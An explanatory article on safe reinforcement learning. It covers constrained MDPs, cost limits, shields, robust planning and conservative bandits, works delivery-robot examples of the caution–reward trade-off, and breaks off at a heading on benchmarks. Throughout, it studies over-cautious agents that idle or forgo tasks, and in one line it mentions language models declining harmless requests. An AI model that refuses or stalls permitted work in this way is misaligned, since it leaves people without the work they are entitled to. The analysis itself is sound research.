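# Caution versus task performance in safe reinforcement learning, and how much caution users accept

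## What conservativeness means in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep harm low during training, after deployment, or both. This requirement often conflicts with doing the task well. For example, a delivery drone that stays far from every building is less likely to hit one but takes longer to arrive. An agent is conservative to the extent that it gives up performance to reduce the chance or amount of harm. It is over-conservative when it gives up more performance than meeting the safety requirement takes.

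At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for the drone, its position and the wind) and picks an action, such as flying north. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing the task. The agent picks actions using its policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward over a whole run, or episode. Nobody has to show the agent how to do the task. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this approach suits problems, such as chess, where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not.

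An agent that learns by trial and error makes errors, and some of them hurt people. The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of a set of simulated test environments, illustrates the problem with this approach using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly, even after the fines. The alternative is to measure harm separately from reward, as a "cost", and to choose an acceptable collision rate at the start. The training procedure then raises the penalty until the car meets that rate.

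Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued more fully for keeping reward and cost separate in the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A designer cannot know before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, they observed. Too small a penalty gives an unsafe agent, and too severe a penalty may give one that learns nothing. They also expected the same cost to apply across tasks, because a robot must not strike a human whatever it is assembling. Finally, they noted that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. Without such a point, it would be hard to define too much caution.

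Critics reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it makes the agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward does. Ray and colleagues agreed that costs can be wrong, but answered that costs, like rewards, can come from people's judgements. Safety then depends on the quality of those judgements.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of all this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action; "constrained" refers to the limit on cost. In the notation of Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the problem is

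$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

Here π is the policy and τ is one episode of following it. At step t, the reward is r_t and the cost is c_t, which is never negative. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on J_C. The aim is to find the policy that does the task best among those whose average harm is at most d. Many papers also discount later rewards and costs by a factor γ slightly below 1. An agent can have several costs, each with its own limit, as in *CSPO* (2026).

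Tetteh and Fleming ran episodes of up to 1,000 steps in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks, with the cost limit d set to 25. In the running tasks, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise, so the robot may speed for 25 steps per episode on average.

Ray and colleagues describe the limit d, 25 in this case, as a setting that a human selects, and Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object to the practice for that reason in *SB-TRPO*. They argue that a positive limit is fine for wear and tear or battery use, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is "acceptable", so in such cases the limit should be zero. The argument is strong for a robot arm beside a person, but harder to apply where a limit of zero cannot be met. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues observe in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a drone cannot rule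 out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically. Someone then has to name a tolerable risk.

### Settings that make an agent more or less cautious

The cost limit d controls conservativeness most directly. When it is lowered, fewer policies qualify, so the best remaining policy's task performance can only stay the same or fall. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) listed the choice of threshold first among the drawbacks of constrained methods, because a poor choice is either too permissive or too restrictive.

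Conservativeness can also refer to the weight on cost during training, the Lagrange multiplier λ. Many algorithms maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), raising λ when the agent's cost exceeds the limit and lowering λ when the cost falls below it. At the optimum, λ equals the reward lost for each unit the limit is tightened. Wagner and colleagues report that, in practice, small penalties often lead to unsafe policies and large ones to over-cautious policies that complete few tasks. Values of λ are hard to compare across tasks. For one method, Tetteh and Fleming used weights of roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation and 20 to 30 for running, because rewards in the running tasks are about a hundred times larger.

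An agent can also plan for bad outcomes instead of the average. García and Fernández's survey repeats a small example in which one policy returns about 311 on average but about 44 in the worst case, while another always returns about 310. An agent that maximizes average return chooses the first policy. A worst-case planner chooses the second, which gives up about 1 point of average return and raises the worst-case return by about 266. However, the survey also reports a test of worst-case learning in a simulated world with a cliff, where the extreme pessimism did more harm than good. A compromise version that weighted the best and worst prospects equally was about as pessimistic, but it sometimes reached the goal, which the pure version did not.

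Pessimism about uncertain estimates is set separately from the cost limit, though the two can look the same in an agent's behavior. The limit in a CMDP applies to the real environment, but in the set-up of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the agent does not know how that environment behaves. It has to estimate future cost, often with a learned predictor, or safety critic, and it may add a margin for uncertainty. This margin can severely reduce task performance. On speed-limited running tasks, *COP-Q* (2026) reports that two rival methods with conservative estimates ended at nearly zero cost and substantially lower return. A pessimistic agent also explores less, so it has less chance to discover when its cost estimates are too high. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes this as an inherent trade-off.

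Some systems leave the policy unchanged and add a safety filter, or shield, that replaces any action that would take the agent out of the safe set, the states from which it can still avoid harm. How cautious the shield is depends on where the boundary of that set is drawn. The probabilistic shields of Könighofer and colleagues allow an action if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the chance of disaster within a set number of steps is at most ε. In their demonstration, a drone delivers a package in gusty wind. With ε at zero, it flew all the way round a building and ended with a lower reward than with ε at 0.03 or 0.05, when it took the gap between the buildings. Agents with these looser shields also learned faster and got more reward than an agent with no shield, so *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives one example of moderate caution improving task performance. A shield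 that underestimates the size of the safe set intervenes when the agent is in no danger, and *RECREG* (2026) traces over-conservative shields to this cause.

Finally, the agent can stop and ask a person. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider an agent with two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and a wrong choice can't be undone. Their agent therefore asks a mentor when its current state is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on its own experience. They prove that, if knowledge transfers between similar states, both the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help shrink towards zero. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related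 design, which hands control to a trusted mentor when the agent's uncertainty indicates that further optimisation is risky. In these designs, caution takes up a person's time, in addition to or instead of reducing the agent's reward.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "conservative" for at least three properties of an agent. The simplest is a low cost limit, which means the agent accepts little harm. The second is that the agent allows for error in its estimates by acting as if the truth were worse than its best guess. The third is that the agent stays close to a baseline policy that people already know to be tolerable, and departs from it only when it can do so without falling below some standard.

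The third usage comes from work on exploration. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) uses "conservative" for a performance requirement that must hold in every episode of learning, as when a robot must not damage itself while it learns to walk. An agent that starts with no information cannot guarantee zero violations while it explores, so *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) assumes that the agent starts with a safe baseline policy.

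An agent can have one of these properties without the others. It may have a generous cost limit and still act slowly because it treats its estimates as unreliable. Another agent may stay close to a baseline policy that was unsafe to begin with. The remedies also differ. If an agent's estimates are poor, more data can fix the problem without changing the limit. If the baseline is too cautious, careful exploration can improve on it. But if an agent is slow because the limit is low, and it already does as well as that limit allows, only a higher limit will speed it up, and raising the limit is a decision about how much harm to accept.

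### Harm on one side, unfinished work on the other

Too little caution leads to damage, which can go unnoticed when task scores are good. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an unshielded agent in a grid world with lava reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

Too much caution leaves the task undone. Tetteh and Fleming found both this failure and the opposite one, too little caution, on a single task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. Three algorithms earned returns of about 25, but their average costs were 47 to 52, around twice the limit. A fourth kept its average cost to 19, within the limit, but its return was 2.9.

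The most conservative agent does nothing. A robot parked in an empty corner touches no hazard and breaks no speed limit, so it often satisfies the safety constraint perfectly. For this reason, Tetteh and Fleming judge cost only together with return. Ray and colleagues instead proposed ranking every agent within the cost limit above every agent outside it. Taken literally, this rule ranks a motionless robot above one that finishes every job but slightly exceeds the limit. The rule is defensible if the limit marks a real boundary between safe and unsafe, but poor if somebody picked the number for convenience.

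Doing nothing can also be unsafe. In some of the environments that Ray and colleagues built, moving objects hit a robot that stands in their path. A car stopped on a motorway faces a similar danger.

Computer scientists formally distinguish avoiding harm from completing a task. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drone's arrival. Shields handle safety properties much more easily, because an observer can see a collision when it happens but can't say at any particular moment that the drone will never arrive. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield that forces progress may intervene too early, when the agent would have reached the goal unaided.

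### Safe on average, or safe on every run

The limit in a CMDP applies to average cost, so an algorithm can meet it even when some episodes far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming give an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, well below a limit of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. They therefore also measure conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which is 100 in this example. In the driving task, the algorithm that met the limit had given up most of its return and had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes still averaged 139.

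A policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions within an episode, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that, for a chemical plant with a maximum temperature, such a constraint limits expected cost over many episodes but does not forbid any single instance of overheating.

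Stricter requirements exist. One kind, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez set out, limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold η:

$$P\Big(\sum_t c_t > \eta\Big) \le \epsilon.$$

An even stricter constraint caps the cost of every step, and the cap must hold with probability one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) associates this form with planetary exploration and medical treatment. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also require that the agent never enter a failure state, arguing that constrained Markov decision processes can still permit rare catastrophes.

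A carefully chosen limit on an average can also enforce a limit on a probability, but it can be stricter than necessary. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost that, without discounting, amounts to requiring that the expected number of unsafe steps in a run be at most δ. The chance of at least one unsafe step can never exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still exceed the limit on the average. Suppose δ = 0.01 and a policy takes unsafe steps in only one run out of a thousand, but takes 50 of them in that run. Its chance of failure is 0.001, a tenth of the allowed level, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, five times the limit, so the constraint rules it out. The formula itself is therefore over-conservative, because it requires the agent to be more careful than the stated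 aim does.

### What the evidence has to settle

In principle, the trade-off curve shows how much reward an agent gives up for caution, because it plots the highest reward attainable at each cost limit. Experiments offer rougher measures, such as the ratio of safety gained to reward lost in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026).

An agent on the curve gives up only the reward its limit requires, so the avoidable loss is how far an agent falls below the curve. Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal safety filter, one that steps in only when an action would leave the largest possible safe set, does not reduce long-run performance below that of the best safe policy. Real filters are not ideal, and experiments have to measure how far they fall short.

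Neither the formula nor the benchmarks show how much caution people accept, because the limit d is an input to both. Passengers, factory workers and bystanders may want different limits, and so may users of a language model that declines harmless requests.

An agent might also learn the right level of caution from people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) covers the case where the agent is given neither a cost function nor a limit and must infer both from human preferences.

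## What theory says caution must cost

How much reward an agent must give up when the cost limit d tightens depends on the task, but the general shape of the relationship follows from mathematics alone. Write J*(d) for the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most d. The trade-off curve, which plots J*(d) against d, never falls or gets steeper as the limit loosens. Its slope is the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

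### A delivery robot with three options

Suppose a delivery robot can make each trip by one of two routes, or stay put. The fast route crosses a busy yard and earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 4. The slow route earns 6 at a cost of 1. Staying put has zero reward and cost.

With a limit of 1, the robot does best by always taking the slow route. With a limit of 2, it can do better by varying its route. If it goes slowly on two trips out of three and fast on the third, its average cost is exactly 2 and its average reward is 7.33. With a limit of one half, it can make only every other delivery, by the slow route, for an average reward of 3. The same reasoning at every limit gives

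$$J^*(d) = \begin{cases} 6d & \text{if } 0 \le d \le 1,\\ 6 + \tfrac{4}{3}(d-1) & \text{if } 1 \le d \le 4,\\ 10 & \text{if } d \ge 4. \end{cases}$$

Above 4, tightening the allowance doesn't reduce reward, because the robot already takes the fast route every time. Between 4 and 1, each unit of tightening reduces reward by 4/3. Below 1, each unit reduces it by 6, four and a half times as much.

The kink at d = 1 marks exactly how far one can reduce harm "before the task degrades". As d falls from 4 to 1, average reward drops because the robot delivers some packages more slowly, but it still delivers all of them. Below 1, it starts to leave packages undelivered. Real tasks have far more than three options, so researchers have to estimate the curve by training agents at different settings.

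### Why the curve has this shape

The curve never gets steeper (mathematicians call such a curve concave) because an agent can mix policies. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, represents a policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Given any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies lie halfway between theirs, so its reward and cost lie halfway between theirs too. The best policy for the halfway limit must do at least as well as that one. For any share μ between 0 and 1,

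$$J^*\big(\mu d_1 + (1-\mu) d_2\big) \ge \mu J^*(d_1) + (1-\mu) J^*(d_2).$$

With finitely many states and actions, finding the best policy is a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are weighted sums. The trade-off curve therefore consists of straight segments joined at kinks, like the robot's. Shwartz and Altman (1991) used such a program to study how the optimal value and policy change with a problem's parameters.

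The link between the slope and the multiplier rests on a theorem of Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. For any weight λ ≥ 0, the highest value of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) over all policies, including those that break the limit, is at least J*(d). This is because a policy that meets the limit has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0, so subtracting the second term does not lower its value. Each λ therefore gives a ceiling on J*(d). According to the theorem, the lowest ceiling, at some weight λ*, equals J*(d) exactly, so there is no "duality gap". This is surprising because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, and problems without that property often have a gap.

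Now let π′ be the best policy for some other limit d′. The ceiling at λ* holds for every policy, including π′, so

$$J^*(d) \ge J_R(\pi') - \lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi') - d\big) \ge J^*(d') - \lambda^*(d' - d).$$

Rearranging gives J*(d′) ≤ J*(d) + λ*(d′ − d), so a straight line of slope λ* touches the curve at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. For the robot, λ* is 6 for limits below 1 and 4/3 for limits between 1 and 4. At the kink, where d = 1, any value from 4/3 to 6 satisfies the inequality. A user who chooses that limit therefore reveals only a range for how much reward they would give up to avoid a unit of harm.

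Instead of setting a limit, a designer could charge the robot a fixed penalty λ per unit of cost. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues show that penalties and limits trace out the same trade-off curve, but they warn that the relationship between the two is not simple. For example, the robot's penalised scores are 10 − 4λ for the fast route, 6 − λ for the slow route and 0 for staying put. At a penalty of 1.3 it always takes the fast route, with a cost of 4, and at 1.4 it always takes the slow one, with a cost of 1. At exactly 4/3, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so no penalty selects the specific mixture that a limit of 2 requires. Above 6, the robot never leaves the depot. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) describes such policies as "safe because they do not achieve the goal".

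### What these results assume

The curve is concave only if the agent may randomise. If the robot has to choose one option and stick to it, its reward is 0 below d = 1, 6 from there up to d = 4, and 10 from d = 4 on, so tightening the limit from 4 to 3.9 lowers the reward by 4. But randomising has drawbacks too. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that randomised policies can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments, because a random number generator makes part of the decision. Randomising also lets the robot exceed the limit on individual trips. At a limit of 2, it still takes the fast route, at twice the limit, on one trip in three.

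The zero-gap theorem also requires that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. Costs are never negative, so no policy can be below a limit of zero, which Wagner and colleagues recommend for catastrophic failures. The general theorem therefore does not cover a zero limit, although in a finite problem linear programming still provides a multiplier there (for the robot, any value of 6 or more).

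A neural network can represent only some of the policies that the theorem covers. Suppose it can approximate any policy to within ε, which measures the total difference in action probabilities in the worst state. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues prove that solving the problem through penalties then gives a value at most

$$\big(B_0 + \lambda_\epsilon^* B\big)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

below J*(d). Here B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost per step, γ is the discount factor and λ*_ε is the multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. A steeper curve allows a larger loss.

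They tried this on a small grid where the shortest way to the goal crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved each penalised problem exactly, the gap nearly disappeared. When they made the policy coarser by grouping cells of the grid, the gap widened, and with very coarse groupings the agent could not learn a successful policy. They concede that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, so these networks cannot approximate every policy.

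The curve also depends on where the agent starts. Tercan and Ozay note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that constrained problems have no single policy that is best for every distribution of starting states. If engineers measure the curve with a robot starting at its depot, the curve may not hold when the robot starts in the yard.

These theorems take the limit d as given. The slope of the best achievable reward as a function of d is the reward lost by avoiding one more unit of harm. The model doesn't describe the people in the yard, so it can't be used to determine whether they would want the robot's owner to accept that loss.

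### When the agent overestimates harm

Now suppose the robot estimates every cost at twice its true value, so that the fast route appears to cost 8 and the slow route 2. When it keeps its estimated cost within d, its true cost stays within d/2, so it earns J*(d/2) instead of J*(d).

| Limit d | Best possible reward | Reward with doubled cost estimates | True cost with doubled estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
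| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.33 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.33 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Over-conservatism lowers reward from 7.33 to 6 at a limit of 2, where half the limit goes unused, and from 6 to 3 at a limit of 1. The same error reduces reward more than twice as much at the lower limit because the curve is steeper below the kink, and it doesn't reduce reward at all at a limit of 8.

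An unused allowance is a useful warning sign of pessimism, but an agent can use its whole allowance and still lose reward because it overestimates costs. Suppose the robot has the correct cost for the fast route but estimates the slow route's cost at 3 instead of 1. With a limit of 2, its best plan based on these estimates is to take the fast route half the time and stay put otherwise. The plan's true average cost is exactly 2, but its average reward is 5, instead of the 7.33 the robot could get with correct estimates.

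Designers still have a reason to prefer overestimates. If the robot halves its estimates of harm, then at a limit of 2 it takes the fast route on every trip and causes 2 units more harm than permitted. Doubling the estimates at the same limit instead loses 1.33 units of reward.

### Planning for the worst model

An agent can also overestimate harm on purpose. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set U of models that might describe the world, called the uncertainty set. The planner then looks for the policy with the best result under the worst of them:

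$$\max_{\pi} \min_{M \in U} J_R(\pi; M).$$

The same idea applies to costs. If the robot has only a range for each route's cost, from the true value to twice that value, and must meet the limit for every cost in that range, it behaves exactly like the robot that doubles every cost.

Such planning can be too pessimistic. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that it may produce a policy that is mediocre under every model in the set. The result also depends heavily on how the set is chosen, which is often by an ad hoc rule. The best estimate gets no special weight, even though it may be close to the truth. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, add that the planning does not use what is known about how likely each model is, so a barely credible model counts as much as the most likely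 one.

An assumption that makes robust policies efficient to compute can also make them more pessimistic. The assumption, called rectangularity, is that the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others, so the worst case can occur in every state at once. A delivery robot would have to plan for the heaviest plausible traffic in the yard and the strongest plausible wind in the alley on the same trip, even if strong wind always keeps traffic away.

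Xu and Mannor's alternative is to give every policy two scores, its performance under the best-estimate model and its performance under the worst model. They then maximise

$$w \cdot (\text{best-estimate performance}) + (1-w) \cdot (\text{worst-case performance})$$

for every weight w from 0 to 1. If only the rewards are uncertain, a technique called parametric linear programming solves the problem for all weights in one pass. The output is the full set of efficient policies, those for which neither score can improve without the other getting worse. The decision maker can look at the whole curve before choosing a point on it.

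Xu and Mannor illustrated the trade-off between expected and worst-case cost with a machine that an operator can either replace or keep running in each period. The running cost becomes more uncertain as the machine wears out. The plan that considered only the best estimate of this cost had an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The fully cautious plan had an expected cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68, so full caution raised the expected cost and lowered the worst-case cost by about 12% each. They then simulated each plan 300 times with random running costs. Plans based on the best estimate did well on average but worse on measures that penalise large deviations, even though the estimates were right on average.

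The method does not extend easily to uncertainty about where actions lead. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, an agent reaches a state where it can take a certain reward of 5 or gamble. The gamble gives a reward of 8 under the best-estimate model and 4 under the worst, and the two models count equally. If the agent's path always leads to this state, it should gamble, because the average reward is 6. If its path leads there only under the worst model, only the reward of 4 counts, so it should take the 5. Because the best action depends on how the agent reached the state, a planner may have to keep track of whole histories, which can make the problem intractable.

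Later work made the worst case less extreme. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) replaced the single uncertainty set with nested sets, each with its own confidence level. Yu and Xu extended this approach to also use known averages and variances. Their planner maximises expected performance under the least favourable probability distribution that fits the available information. In simulated machine replacement and path planning, it outperformed best-estimate planning, ordinary worst-case planning and the 2010 method. Yu and Xu's method still assumes that the uncertainty is independent from state to state.

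People still have to choose how wide to make the uncertainty set and how much weight to give the worst case. Xu and Mannor explicitly leave the weight to the decision maker's preferences, which they consider usually too complicated to write down.

### Keeping most of a baseline's reward while learning

An agent that knows little about its options has to try them, and some will turn out badly. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, analyse this problem using the example of a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its web page but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time.

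Their model is a multi-armed bandit, a learning problem with actions but no changing state. In each round the agent chooses one of K + 1 actions, or "arms", and receives a random reward. Arm 0 is the current web page, with an average reward of μ₀, and the other K arms are the alternatives. If I_s is the arm chosen in round s, the agent must satisfy

$$\mu_{I_1} + \mu_{I_2} + \dots + \mu_{I_t} \;\ge\; t\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0 \quad \text{after every round } t.$$

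The company in the example has α = 0.1. A smaller α means more caution, which here means staying close to a baseline's reward. The model has no separate measure of harm.

Before it tries a new arm, the agent must build up a surplus over the required total reward. Each round on the default arm adds αμ₀ to this surplus, and a round on a new arm that yields no reward subtracts (1 − α)μ₀. The agent therefore needs (1 − α)/α default rounds to offset one such failure, which is 9 rounds at α = 0.1 and 99 at α = 0.01.

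Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a standard method to pick the arm with the highest plausible average reward. Before playing that arm, it checks whether the budget would stay above zero even if every arm it has tried were as poor as is plausible given the data. If not, it plays the default arm.

They measure the price of learning by regret, the expected reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. Let Δ_i be the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm i. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after n rounds is at most

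$$\sum_{i>0:\,\Delta_i>0}\Big(\Delta_i+\frac{4L}{\Delta_i}\Big) + \frac{\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}\Big[\,2(K+1) + 6L\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\max\{\Delta_0-\Delta_i,\;\Delta_i\}}\Big].$$

L depends on the required confidence and grows only logarithmically with n. The first sum is the ordinary price of learning, and the rest is the price of caution. Cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the price of caution by ten. That price also contains the factor Δ₀, the default arm's own shortfall, so caution adds nothing if the default is already the best arm. Over all possible average rewards, regret is at most of order

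$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}.$$

A simpler strategy is to play the default until the budget can cover any later loss before starting to learn. This loses far more reward, because it multiplies the main √n term by about 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding a separate term.

No algorithm can avoid the 1/α penalty altogether. For long enough horizons, and with μ₀ not too close to 0 or 1, Wu and colleagues prove that every algorithm that meets the constraint has, for some set of average rewards, an expected regret of at least

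$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{c\,\alpha\mu_0},\; \sqrt{\frac{Kn}{c}}\right\}, \qquad c = 16e+8 \approx 51.5.$$

This lower bound matches the upper bound except for the logarithmic factor, and it holds even if the constraint applies only at the end. The second term does not depend on α. With four alternatives, μ₀ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, as in one of the paper's simulations, the first term is larger only when α is below about 0.006. In that example, the guaranteed minimum loss from caution is small unless the company demands more than 99% of its baseline. This is consistent with the simulations, where the cautious algorithm with α = 0.1 eventually did almost as well as the unconstrained one.

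These bounds assume that each arm's average reward stays fixed and that extreme rewards are rare. If an adversary may choose the rewards of the new arms, Wu and colleagues can guarantee only that the penalty is at most of order KL²/(αμ₀)², a limit that becomes a hundred times larger when α is cut tenfold. They do not know whether a better algorithm could avoid this. By contrast, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, assume that rewards depend linearly on known features of each action, such as the characteristics of an advertisement. They prove that the extra regret from caution then stays below a fixed amount however long learning lasts.

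The constraint protects the company's running total but does not control how losses are distributed among customers. Gains from thousands of satisfied visitors can offset a very bad experience for a few. Kazerouni and colleagues describe α as the risk a manager is willing to take, but the manager may not be the person who bears it.

### When actions change later states

A bad choice in a bandit affects only one round, but in full reinforcement learning it can also leave the agent in a worse state. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an action may look safe for one step but lead to states from which the agent can no longer meet its constraint. Returning to the baseline policy may not help immediately, because the baseline must then start from a state it might never have reached by itself.

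Even stating the constraint becomes difficult. Comparing long-run average rewards leaves out what the agent has earned so far. Comparing actual earnings is too strict, since even the best policy can earn less than the baseline through bad luck. An average over everything the learning algorithm might have done can't be checked, because the agent sees only one run. Garcelon and colleagues require the expected reward of the sequence of policies the agent has used to be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned from the same starting state.

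Their algorithm works in episodes. At the start of each one, it computes the policy that looks best under optimistic assumptions, then makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward if it follows that policy. If the estimate satisfies the constraint, it runs the policy for the episode. Otherwise it runs the baseline. Leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem, the number of steps it spends on the baseline in T steps is at most of order

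$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\alpha g_b} + \frac{1}{(\alpha g_b)^2},$$

where g_b is the baseline's average reward per step. Total regret still grows in proportion to √T, as it does for the unconstrained algorithm, so caution does not change the long-run rate of learning. But the time spent on the baseline can now grow with √T, whereas it barely grows in the bandit case. If the environment resets after a fixed number of steps, the problem is much closer to a bandit, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

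Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated warehouse whose manager orders stock each month. The best policy earned a reward of 0.603 per step and the baseline earned 0.565, so always following the baseline would have forfeited about 6% of the attainable reward. The cautious learner followed the baseline at first, for longer when α was smaller, and then began to explore. It never violated the constraint, while the unconstrained learner violated it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps.

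The proof assumes that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other whatever policy it follows, so every mistake is reversible. The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible accidents, such as a robot breaking its arm or injuring a pedestrian, which are the ones people most want caution to prevent. The bound also grows with the longest expected time that any policy takes to travel between two states, which can be enormous. Garcelon and colleagues do not know whether these conditions are unavoidable.

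### When the limit itself is uncertain

The results so far apply to agents with a known safety threshold. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers an agent that has to estimate the threshold, such as a car on unfamiliar roads or a doctor working out the safe dose of a new drug. The paper's constraints are minimum safety scores instead of maximum costs, so a higher threshold is stricter. At each step, the agent receives a noisy reading of the threshold. It estimates the threshold by averaging recent readings and calculates a margin of error that narrows as data accumulate. A strict agent adds this margin to its estimate, and a lenient agent subtracts it.

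Zuo and He prove bounds on reward regret and on total constraint violation for both agents. Over T episodes, both quantities grow at most in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithms, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. This is the same rate as for earlier methods that know the threshold. The difference between strict and lenient agents is in the multipliers. With one constraint, the main terms in the bounds on reward regret are

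$$\text{strict: } H^2\sqrt{T}\left[\sqrt{SN} + (1+\rho)\sqrt{\tfrac{SA}{\gamma}}\right], \qquad \text{lenient: } H^2\sqrt{T}\left[\sqrt{SN} + (1+\rho')\right].$$

H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and N the largest number of states that can follow any one action. γ is the share of past episodes the agent uses for its estimate, not a discount factor. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 1, the factor √(SA/γ) is 20.

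The quantities ρ and ρ′ connect the result to the trade-off curve. Each is the reward given up by a policy that meets the threshold with room to spare, divided by that policy's margin. This ratio is never less than the slope of the curve. For the delivery robot with a limit of 2, the slow route gives up 1.33 units of reward for a margin of 1, so the ratio equals the slope there. Being strict about an uncertain limit can therefore sacrifice more reward where the curve is steep.

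Zuo and He conclude that strict thresholds lead to fewer violations but higher reward regret than lenient ones. This is plausible, but their theorems give only upper bounds, and a higher upper bound on regret does not prove that regret is higher. The two bounds on violations are also closer together. With one constraint, the lenient bound has only one extra term that grows with T, of size H²√T.

The total violation is a running sum, so an episode with safety to spare can offset one that falls short, even if someone was hurt in the second. The strict version also assumes that some policy can beat the strict threshold, which is a demanding requirement early in learning, when the margin of error is widest. Zuo and He suggest blending the two thresholds with a weight between 0 and 1, but they prove bounds only for the two extremes, and someone still has to choose the weight. Their agent also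 needs readings of the threshold. If the threshold is the amount of risk that pedestrians will tolerate, someone has to ask them or infer it from their behavior.

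## What simulated benchmarks show when caution is turned up

Researchers mostly estimate the trade-off curve in simulators, where a robot can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone and a program can count every unsafe step.

### The tasks and their limits

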